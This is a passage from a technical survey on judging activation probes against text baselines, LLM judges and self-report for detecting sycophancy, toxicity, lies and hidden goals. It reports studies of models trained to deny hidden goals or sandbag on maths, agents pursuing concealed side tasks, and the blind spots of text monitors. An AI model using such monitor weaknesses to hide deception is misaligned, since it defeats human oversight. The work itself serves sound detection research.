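Input embeddings have almost the same limitation. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector e_t for each token t. If a text has n tokens and contains t n_t times, a linear probe on the average embedding computes

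w · x̄ = Σ (n_t / n)(w · e_t), with the sum over all distinct tokens.

Each token thus adds a fixed amount whatever its neighbours are, as in a word-count classifier. (Some models also add position information at this stage, which changes the formula slightly.) Related words tend to have similar vectors, so a probe trained on "awful" may also respond to "dreadful", which is an advantage over TF-IDF.

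This comparison is useful only if the embeddings are averaged over the text. If a probe uses only the last token and every text ends with the same marker, the probe gets the same embedding for every example and can't tell them apart.

### Sycophancy and emotion

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives up its position because a user objects. GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation, in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. Each combination of model and topic type had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples. The splits were random, and both classes had the same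 average length.

| Model and type of conversation | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, false claims | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Llama, false claims | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The wording of the replies explains why TF-IDF does so well. One sycophantic reply from Gemma begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", while a non-sycophantic one begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." GPT-5-mini had also cut each reply down to the part that stated the model's position. This removed irrelevant text but left mostly the phrases that make word counts effective.

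The smallest leads could be due to chance, but the lead of 0.08 is probably real. Each random split leaves only 100 test examples, so the standard error on a single split is about 0.014 for an AUROC of 0.98 and about 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging over five splits helps, but the splits all draw on the same 1,000 conversations.

Baez and colleagues report TF-IDF only within each type of sycophancy, but testing it across types would have been more informative. On Llama, a probe trained on false claims had an AUROC of only 0.61 on opinions, from which they infer that Llama represents the two types separately. If a TF-IDF classifier trained on false claims also did badly on opinions, different wording could explain the drop just as well. Their steering experiments also suggest separate representations, but they take the steering directions from the same replies.

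The probe has a clearer lead in another comparison. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) used activations from Llama-3.2-3B to classify descriptions of personal situations by emotion. The dataset had 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger. The researchers held out 800 descriptions and chose the layer by cross-validation on the rest.

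| Classifier | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Linear probe on average input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 54.6% |
| Linear probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The two word-level baselines are almost equal, as the formula for embeddings would suggest. The probe's further nine points come from the layers, where the model combines words. With 800 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The probe reached 58.7% with only 80 training descriptions per emotion, which is higher than TF-IDF reached with 320.

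The probe's lead over TF-IDF depends on which emotions the classifier has to separate. In pairwise cross-validation, the probe told fury from gratitude 98.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for TF-IDF. On "afraid" against "terrified", TF-IDF was slightly ahead, at 61.4% to 60.3%. People may use these two labels almost interchangeably, in which case a classifier can't determine which one a writer chose from either the words or the activations.

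### Toxicity, sentiment and the number of labels

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared probes with a TF-IDF classifier that used up to 10,000 words and two-word phrases. The table shows AUROCs for TF-IDF trained on all available labels and for probes trained and tested on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.975 |
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.976 |
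| Content that breaks moderation rules | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.974 |

Lee and Kondor attribute the large gap for sentiment to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Jailbreaking is at the other extreme. When they removed every test text that contained any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF, no jailbreaks remained. A company whose traffic resembled this dataset could use TF-IDF instead of the probe, although attackers who learned this could avoid those words.

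With fewer labels, activations can have a much larger advantage. The next table compares TF-IDF with probes trained from scratch on Qwen-2.5-3B, using equal numbers of labelled examples.

| Labelled examples | Toxicity, TF-IDF | Toxicity, probe | Sentiment, TF-IDF | Sentiment, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.542 | 0.780 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.958 |

On sentiment, the probe leads by about 0.24 at both sizes. With all labels, the lead in the earlier table is 0.13, though that probe uses a larger model. TF-IDF can learn a weight for "dreadful" only if the word occurs in its labelled examples, whereas a language model has already learned from unlabelled text that "dreadful" resembles "awful". The lead on toxicity is much smaller, partly because only about 7.5% of the messages are toxic, so a sample of 25 gives either method only about two toxic messages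 to learn from.

Comparing methods by label count can also exaggerate the advantage of activations. Lee and Kondor transferred a toxicity probe from Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-3B using only unlabelled text, and it had an AUROC of 0.952 on the new model. They point out that this beats TF-IDF trained on 500 labels. But the original probe needed labels, and the same labels could train TF-IDF, which doesn't have to be adapted when the monitored model changes. The fair comparison is with TF-IDF trained on all the labels, which scored 0.904, so the transferred probe still wins but by a smaller margin.

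### Does the margin measure internal information?

Kazei proposes a rule for interpreting such comparisons. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline by more than the variation between cross-validation folds:

margin = probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest text baseline.

Kazei used four baselines. One was TF-IDF, one used simple numerical features of the question, and two added the question's subject area and its expected difficulty. For distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the margin was 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama margin was within the variation between folds.

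The rule also changed how to interpret results on a second task, predicting whether the model's answer would be correct. On Qwen3-1.7B the margin was only 2.4 points, so the probe learned little beyond what could be predicted from the question and its category. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 for Llama. Kazei recommends checking earlier correctness probes with reported accuracies of 80 to 90% against a baseline of this kind.

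Comparing a probe with a word-level baseline such as TF-IDF is a useful safeguard. A tie shows that the dataset doesn't require activations, but it doesn't show that the probe relies on words. Two classifiers can get the same score in different ways, and when TF-IDF already has an AUROC of 0.97, even a perfect probe can lead by only 0.03. To find out what the probe relies on, an evaluator needs texts in which the word cues are missing or misleading.

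Lee and Kondor ran two such tests, using TF-IDF and the toxicity probe transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Toxicity test set | TF-IDF AUROC | Transferred probe AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| Without texts containing the 50 most predictive words | 0.751 | 0.969 |
| Toxic and harmless texts with similar vocabulary | 0.706 | 0.852 |

The probe led TF-IDF by 0.05 on the standard test and by 0.22 on texts without the obvious words. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to TF-IDF, because the researchers used its weights to choose which words to remove. However, the probe did no worse without those words, so it can't have depended on them much. Its score fell by about 0.10 when the vocabularies were matched, either because it uses some vocabulary cues or because those texts are harder to classify.

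Beating TF-IDF also doesn't show that a probe uses internal information. The text and the model's weights fully determine the activations for a prompt, so the probe's margin over the baseline measures what the baseline failed to extract from the text. TF-IDF ignores word order almost entirely, and a probe on any competent language model may beat it because the model processes language better. Another language model given the same text would have that advantage too. Kazei acknowledges that the baselines probably understate what a general text classifier could do.

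In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) compared TF-IDF and activation classifiers on reasoning text from four models. They placed the models in five settings where deceiving could benefit them, including a card game and used-car sales. For many of the sentences in a model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations from that point to estimate how likely the model was to deceive. They then trained classifiers on four settings to find sentences that raised this probability by more than 30 percentage points, and tested them on the fifth. The TF-IDF classifiers never exceeded an AUROC of 0.544, while the activation classifiers scored 0.645 to 0.714.

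But the text contained evidence that people could use. In a check on 100 examples, Merrill and Srivastava showed five readers the reasoning, either stopping just before the decisive sentence or including it. The majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases without the sentence and in 78.7% with it. All these examples ended in deception, so the check doesn't measure the readers' false-alarm rate. It does suggest that TF-IDF failed mainly because the vocabulary changed between settings, and that a better text classifier might close some of the gap with activation-based classifiers.

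A probe's win over a baseline means more when the label depends on more than the text. Whether Qwen will refuse a question depends on Qwen, so Kazei's margin for refusals is more suggestive than a similar margin for sentiment would be. A further test could train a probe to predict Qwen's refusals from a different model's activations on the same questions. If this probe did as well as the one trained on Qwen's activations, the useful information would not be specific to Qwen.

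### Shuffled labels

Text baselines test whether classifying the data requires activations. Other controls test whether the probe's training and evaluation could produce a good score even when there is no signal to learn. The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and score it on correctly labelled test data. Bollepally and colleagues got 10.6% this way, compared with 10% by chance. With 800 test examples, this 0.6-point difference is well within sampling error.

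A score far above chance on shuffled labels would point to a mistake in the evaluation, such as choosing among many probes by their test scores. But a probe can pass this control and still rely on accidental cues. If toxic texts are longer, for example, shuffling breaks the label's link to length as well as to toxicity, so a probe that only measures length will also score at chance.

Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how large a margin can arise by luck. Kazei takes the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe even if the activations contain nothing useful. After comparing the results with those for shuffled labels, Kazei warns against treating margins of around one point as evidence. For such a test to work, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. With B shuffles, of which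 k give a margin at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles matches the real margin, p is 0.01.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many parameters can learn a task from its labels, using the activations only to identify words. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when researchers mostly used probes to study grammar. In a typical task, the probe has to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing about grammar helps with this, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. They defined

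selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The values in this example are invented.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| Large nonlinear network | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it can also memorise arbitrary labels almost perfectly, so its 93% accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations themselves distinguish nouns from verbs.

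Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular nonlinear probes had low selectivity. Linear probes were more selective and about as accurate. Considering selectivity could also change which layer looked best, since probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, but probes on the second were considerably more selective.

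These results helped justify simple probes, which are now the usual choice for detecting concepts. But a linear probe can still memorise its training data. Baez and colleagues trained on 800 conversations, and each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of the training data, even a random one, so high training accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the concept. Kazei limits memorisation by reducing each activation to 16 principal components before training.

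The original control task also needs adapting, because concept detectors usually label whole texts. An evaluator can give one random label to each template, topic or source. A score well above chance on this control task shows that the split between training and test data leaks. Giving each text its own random label doesn't help, because no probe can predict the labels of new texts, so selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance.

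### Activations from an untrained model

An evaluator can also run the same texts through a network with the same architecture but random weights, and train a new probe on its activations. This network has not learned anything about language, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. If this probe reaches 80% accuracy and a probe on the trained model reaches 82%, the model's training has contributed little to the result.

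In a related control, Lee and Kondor transferred their probes to a randomly initialised copy of Qwen-2.5-7B through a mapping learned from unlabelled text. The AUROC was 0.511 for sentiment and 0.580 for toxicity, but 0.632 for harmful content, where they think some surface cues remained. This shows that the transfer method mostly depends on a trained model. Training new probes on the random network would be a stricter control, since those probes could learn word cues from the labels.

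## Language models as competing detectors

Beating a word counter doesn't show that activations contain anything beyond the text, so an evaluator also needs a baseline that can interpret what the text means. This is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the same texts for the concept. A poor judge makes a probe look better than it is, so the evaluator needs to put as much work into the judge as into the probe.

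### Building a strong judge

The prompt should include the labellers' definition and rules for common borderline cases. For toxicity, it might define a toxic comment as one that insults or threatens a person or group, and exclude comments that quote an insult in order to report it. Without that exclusion, the judge may flag news reports and score lower because the prompt left out a rule.

The definition probably mattered a great deal in a test by Cooney and colleagues. They had 31 language models answer trivia questions, sometimes under instructions or pressure to lie, and asked GPT-5.5 Pro to rate from 0 to 10 its confidence that each model had lied. Only a rating of 8 or more ("definitely lying") counted as a detection. On four models that don't write out any reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, while an activation probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. But the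 researchers had kept only questions that each model normally answers correctly, so a wrong answer was nearly always a lie. A judge that flagged wrong answers would probably have scored much higher.

A few labelled examples in the prompt can settle cases that the definition leaves open. They should come from the probe's training data and include some hard negatives. The judge may also rely on accidental features of the examples, such as their length, so the evaluator should check on validation data whether the examples help.

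Breaking the task into steps can help too. In the method that EleutherAI entered in the July 2026 lie-detection contest, the judge first answers the user's question without seeing the assistant's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, dropping any persona, emphasis and hedging. Finally, it labels the reply "honest" or "deceptive". Under the prompt's instructions, a single confident false claim makes the whole reply deceptive.

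A judge that only answers yes or no is at a disadvantage when the metric is AUROC. If it flags a share r of the positives and a share f of the negatives, then, counting ties as half,

AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = (r + 1 − f) / 2,

which is just its balanced accuracy. Subtracting the log-probability of "honest" from that of "deceptive" gives a continuous score, which can also rank texts that get the same verdict.

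EleutherAI's prompt labels the two options A and B, and the judge answers twice, with the options swapped the second time. Suppose the text moves the judge's score by s towards "deceptive", and the letter A has an advantage of b whatever it stands for. If A means "honest" the first time, the two scores are s − b and s + b, which average to s. With s = 0.5 and b = 1.2, the scores would be −0.7 ("honest") and 1.7 ("deceptive"), which average to 0.5. If the judge answered in only one order, a constant b would just shift the threshold, but a b that varied from text to text would also distort the ranking.

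Some judges don't provide probabilities, so evaluators ask them for a number from 0 to 100. These judges tend to reuse a few numbers, which can sharply reduce recall at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Nemotron-3 Ultra rate the steps of its own agent runs for suspicious behaviour. In one environment, it gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the harmless steps. Any threshold that flagged a step therefore produced a false positive rate (FPR) above 1%, so recall at 1% FPR was zero, although the AUROC was 0.866. Averaging several sampled ratings for each step would probably break many of these ties.

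The evaluator should use the same validation data to choose the judge's prompt and the probe's layer and pooling rule, and should try about as many prompts as probe configurations. If the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, the comparison should include a judge fine-tuned on the same examples. Otherwise, the probe's lead may come from the labels rather than the activations.

### Asking the monitored model

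Self-report is a separate baseline that measures the monitored model's preference between "Yes" and "No" when it is asked whether it was truthful. It needs no labelled examples or stored activations, so a probe that only matches it adds little.

Self-report differs from self-monitoring, in which the same model judges its own transcript, given to it as text in a new conversation. Like any other judge, a self-monitor has no access to instructions or reasoning that the evaluator left out of the transcript.

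Some models report on themselves poorly. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, and it falsely confessed on four of them. It answered "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked if it had a secret objective. A model trained to have a hidden objective gave the same two answers. On questions about four specific behaviours that nobody had trained it to show, Llama confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. An evaluator should therefore try several wordings and ask the same questions of a model known not to have the goal.

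How the conversation is framed can also matter. The self-evaluation baseline supplied in the lie-detection contest had an average AUROC of only 0.513. EleutherAI instead presented the conversation for audit, as if another assistant had written the replies. This worked very well for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for the Gemma and Nemotron models.

### Matching the conditions

Even a well-built language model judge can do better or worse than an activation classifier for reasons unrelated to activations. The table lists what the evaluator should match between the two, and what to report when that isn't possible.

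| Condition | Fair comparison | Otherwise report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible context | The judge receives every message that the monitored model received | What the judge lacked, and whether it reveals the label |
| Reasoning text | Both methods have it, or neither does | Results with and without it |
| Training labels | A fine-tuned judge learns from the probe's training examples | How many labels each method used |
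| Tuning effort | Similar numbers of candidates, compared on the same validation data | How many prompts, questions and probes the evaluator tried |
| Judge strength | The judge is at least as capable as the monitored model | The judge's name, version and reasoning setting |
| Refused requests | The judge answers every request | The refusal rate in each class, and how refusals count |

Context is the hardest condition to match between a probe and a judge. When a system prompt instructs a model to lie, evaluators often withhold it from the judge because it would reveal the label. The model's activations still depend on that prompt, so the probe may benefit from information the judge doesn't have. Evaluators can recompute the activations without the prompt, but these are no longer the activations the model had when it lied.

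The choice of judge can affect accuracy more than the rest of the method does. In the first week of the contest, one team's text-only method had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while EleutherAI's had 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the leading method because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

### The Aletheia competition

The contest, Aletheia's Quest, compared many detectors on the same data. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by language models. The models came from three families, had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. In the black-box track, detectors could use the conversation, the suspect model's answers to questions, and a smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The contest had two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.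 The table averages EleutherAI's reported results over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris, AUROC | Notus, AUROC | Overall AUROC | Iris, balanced accuracy | Notus, balanced accuracy | Overall balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge supplied by the organisers | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 | 0.821 | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| Supplied probe with the best overall AUROC | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 | 0.565 | 0.511 | 0.538 |
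| EleutherAI's black-box method | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 | 0.901 | 0.763 | 0.832 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.833 | 0.890 |

A better judging procedure raised the overall AUROC by 0.168, and adding internal information raised it by another 0.019. Nearly all of the gain from better judging came from Notus. On Iris, the supplied judge already ranked lies above honest replies almost perfectly, so a team that tested only on Iris would have had little reason to improve the judge.

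The supplied judge's balanced accuracy on Iris was much lower than its AUROC, which means its threshold was badly placed. Internal information also raised overall balanced accuracy by 0.058, a larger gain than in AUROC. A company that needs yes/no decisions might therefore value the white-box method more than the small gain in AUROC suggests.

Activations may account for little of that gain. EleutherAI's white-box method gave equal weight to the judge's score and the suspect model's assessment of its own conversation, which was calculated from the model's output probabilities. It used an activation probe only when a transcript included tool use and the judge found no claims to check. EleutherAI didn't publish a version without the probe, so the probe's contribution is unknown.

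The supplied probes' performance varied widely between models. One that used a follow-up question had an AUROC of 0.989 on Iris for Qwen, better than the supplied judge's 0.964, but only 0.479 for Nemotron. Another had 0.854 for Qwen and 0.338 for Gemma, where it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies, by a statistically significant margin.

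These results come from one team that put most of its effort into the judge. Its two researchers and their coding agents tested about 290 detectors in a month, and teams could submit to the public leaderboard every half hour, so the scores in the table partly reflect selection. The final ranking was to use a private test set. On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track with a fine-tuned model and a single pass over each transcript. In both teams' results, a text-only method came within about 0.02 of the best white-box method on this data.

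### When the text can't reveal the label

EleutherAI suspects that text-only methods did so well partly because most of the lies concerned facts about the world, which a judge can check. To test this, the team built a dataset in which every reply was the same. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired each question with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." This reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest.

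Three judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76 on these conversations. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When questions were grouped by whether the judge knew the answer, the judges' scores were no better than chance within each group. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew.

A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and "I don't know" is a lie for 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A detector that looks only at difficulty has an AUROC of

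0.8 × 0.8 + ½(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80,

even though the replies contain no information at all.

Detection from text alone is impossible only when the whole text, including the question, is equally likely to have either label. Every score computed from the text then has the same distribution in both classes, so any judge, however capable, has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Where the evidence is | Example | What a text-only judge can do |
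| --- | --- | --- |
| The visible text | An insult, or a reply that contradicts a tool result | Detect it |
| General knowledge | A model denies knowing a famous fact | Often infer it |
| The model's reasoning text | The model writes that it will deny a goal | Detect it if the reasoning is visible |
| Only the model itself | The same denial from a model with the goal and one without it | No better than chance |

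A concept can move between rows when the evaluator changes what the judge receives. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect text monitoring to fail on their test of politically sensitive questions because they assume that the only available judges are models developed in China and that these would not flag the false statements. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers, so a judge without that restriction could find the evidence in the text. A probe that wins this test has therefore beaten only a restricted set of judges. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the larger Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3. Self-report varied from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 models and was almost perfect on Kimi K3.

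### Probes and text monitors on agent transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues' October 2026 study of probes trained on the FIBS dataset makes a strong case that probes can beat text monitors even where the text contains evidence. They tested detectors on agents in two environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs its system prompt also gave it a side task to hide from the user. The positives were all steps from the first step towards the side task onwards. The negatives were the earlier steps and every step of the honest runs.

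After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed a probe score from the activations. The text monitors read the transcript up to that step and rated it from 0 to 100. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. At a 1% false positive rate, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, depending on the environment. Kimi K3 refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored, so refusals can't explain its lower detection rate there.

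The researchers picked the best of four probe designs for each agent after seeing the results. On SHADE-Arena, the best design for Qwen was a probe that uses how activations vary together across tokens. It caught 73.0% of positive steps at a 1% false positive rate, while two of the other designs caught 50.3% and 21.8%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best design was a set of simple linear probes, which caught 45.6%, while the best design for Qwen caught 29.1%. A developer who had to choose a design in advance might not get the reported lead.

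The next table compares recall on SHADE-Arena for two monitors from commercial providers and the probe that did best at 1% FPR on each agent.

| Agent | FPR limit | Probe | GPT-6.1 Sol monitor | Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2% | 83.3% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 93.6% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1% | 45.6% | 0% | 0% |
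| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 2% | 63.7% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 5% | 78.9% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% |

These monitors can have 0% recall at the 1% false positive rate (FPR) limit even if they can tell the two classes apart. Providers' safety filters blocked some requests and the models refused others, and the researchers gave both the highest suspicion score. If that happens on more than 1% of harmless steps, no threshold can meet a 1% limit. Sol also gave many harmless steps a score of 100. Its recall on the Qwen agent rose from 0% to 60.3% when the measured FPR was allowed to reach 1.1%. At the 5% limit, a text monitor beat every probe on two of the three agents.

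How refusals are scored can completely change a result. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the positive steps on the Qwen agent and about 5% of the negative ones. If refusals count as no alarm, its AUROC is no better than chance. If they count as alarms, the refusals alone catch about half of the positives, but at an FPR of about 5%. A developer whose monitor isn't subject to the filters behind these refusals might get quite different results from the same model.

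All the thresholds come from the negative steps of the test set. This treats the detectors equally but doesn't show how well thresholds chosen in advance would have worked.

The probes won more clearly on BashArena. On the steps that the text monitors scored, one probe design beat every monitor on all three agents. For the Qwen agent, it caught 73% of positive steps at 1% FPR, while the Haiku monitor caught 35%, although their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.980 and 0.976). Haiku also labelled the steps, using rules for each side task that the monitors didn't have. Any errors that the labeller and monitor shared would have favoured the monitor.

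However, the researchers used a more specific question for the probes on BashArena, after comparing three questions on the same test transcripts. It asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. On the Qwen agent, this question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 compared with the one used on SHADE-Arena. The best probe led the Haiku monitor by only 0.004, so it would probably have fallen behind with the original question.

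The monitors were also all action-only, so they never received the agent's reasoning. In the side-task example that Hollinsworth and colleagues print, the reasoning openly discusses the side task, so a monitor with access to it would probably have done better. A company that can read its agents' reasoning today can't conclude from these results that a probe would beat its best monitor.

The probes' input included earlier reasoning only on Kimi K3. The researchers tested probes with and without it on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and keeping it changed AUROC by less than 0.02, so this difference in input alone may not matter much.

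The system prompt seems more important. The monitors didn't receive it, but the agent's activations depend on it, and in the side-task runs it describes the side task. Having those instructions in the context may make it easier for a probe to recognise a step towards the side task, though the probe can't beat the monitors just by detecting such a prompt, because the harmless steps at the start of those runs count as negatives. The probe's advantage might be smaller for an agent that started misbehaving on its own, without such instructions.

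### Two results on hidden goals

The two main studies of hidden goals seem to disagree. Cooney and colleagues found that probes did poorly on models trained to deny a hidden goal or belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same models and concluded that probes can detect most of these denials.

Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe described earlier and a new "did you lie?" probe. For the new probe, they asked each model which country a famous city is in, had it answer honestly or lie, and then asked if it had lied. They trained the probe on activations at the yes/no answer. A third detector used the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians.

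| Detector | Prompted lies, AUROC | Hidden goals, AUROC | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Hidden goals, balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

To find the cause, the researchers tested a model without this fine-tuning, using a system prompt that told it to hide its belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained models. The other two detectors were near chance on the prompted model too, so they probably don't generalise to this kind of lie.

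Hollinsworth and colleagues designed a comparison to resemble this test. In it, their best probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven models, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. But the input to their probe included the model's reasoning, which states the hidden goal in these examples. With the reasoning removed and a question about truthfulness added, the median on the same models was 0.90. That is still a substantial improvement over the "did you lie?" probe, though part of the original gap may have come from the reasoning text.

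The rest of the gap has at least two sources. Linear probes on a single layer, trained on the FIBS data, had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 over the four deeper layers tested. The larger probe therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap at the best of these layers and all of it at the worst. At the best layer, the other half comes from other differences, such as more varied training data and different test questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test data to pick the best layer, and they didn't separate the effects of the other differences.

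The studies also look further apart than they are because Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. With the reasoning removed, the newer probe had a median recall of 40% at 2% FPR across eight models (the seven from Cooney and colleagues and the Bird Labs model). That is a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues count as poor. The thresholds aren't identical, but both studies suggest that a probe set to raise few false alarms would miss many of these lies.

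In the newer result, a probe that detected only the topic would have an average AUROC of about 0.5 across the models. Each model's lies and honest denials concern different topics, so the topic could affect the scores. But each goal is the subject of lies in one model and of honest denials in the others, so a topic with high scores would raise the AUROC on one model and lower it on the rest.

Self-report did about as well as the probe on these eight models. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and its median recall at 2% FPR was 39%. The two methods did well on different models. On a model trained to give Anthropic researchers overly positive feedback, the probe caught 42% of the lies and self-report caught 7%. On one trained to promote itself, self-report caught 43% and the probe caught 17%.

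The probe and self-report both did worst on a model trained to underperform on maths questions in English, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.72 respectively. The probe's AUROC on this model rose to 0.93 when the transcript also included an earlier question of this kind and the model's answer. This longer transcript shows the model making a deliberate mistake just before it denies making such mistakes, so a text-only judge might also detect the lie.

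## Measuring what activations add to existing methods

In many of these comparisons, a probe and a text-based detector had similar scores. A company that already runs one of them can't tell from the ranking whether adding the other would improve its results. A weaker detector that catches cases the existing one misses is more worth adding than a detector that scores almost as well as the existing one but fails on the same texts, which would add little.

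The normal model used earlier to relate AUROC to recall can show how much this matters. Suppose two detectors separate the average positive from the average negative by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, and their scores have a correlation of ρ within each class. The best weighted sum of the two scores then separates the classes by

d = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

The table starts from a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and adds a second one.

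| Detector added | Its own AUROC | Correlation with the first | AUROC together | Recall at 1% FPR together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 0.950 | 50% |
| Weak, unrelated errors | 0.80 | 0 | 0.968 | 61% |
| Weak, related errors | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.950 | 50% |
| Strong, similar errors | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.951 | 50% |

The weak detector with unrelated errors raises recall by 11 points, while the strong one barely raises it. In general, a new detector adds nothing when d₂ = ρd₁, because its score is then a noisy copy of the first detector's.

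On real data, an evaluator can measure what activations add by fitting a small logistic regression to the probe's score and the existing method's score, then comparing its test results with those of the existing score alone. The regression should be fitted on validation data, because a probe's scores on its own training examples are unrealistically good and would make the regression rely on the probe too much. Averaging any two detectors tends to cancel some noise, whatever their inputs, so before crediting the gain to activations, the evaluator needs to check that adding a second text-based detector doesn't help just as much.

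### The quiver-of-arrows test

Kantamneni and colleagues measured added value in a different way, by simulating someone who picks one method for each task. They call the available methods a quiver and each method an arrow. For every dataset, the test has four steps:

1. Train five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
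2. Choose the one with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add SAE probes to the list, choose again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second.

This example uses invented values for three methods.

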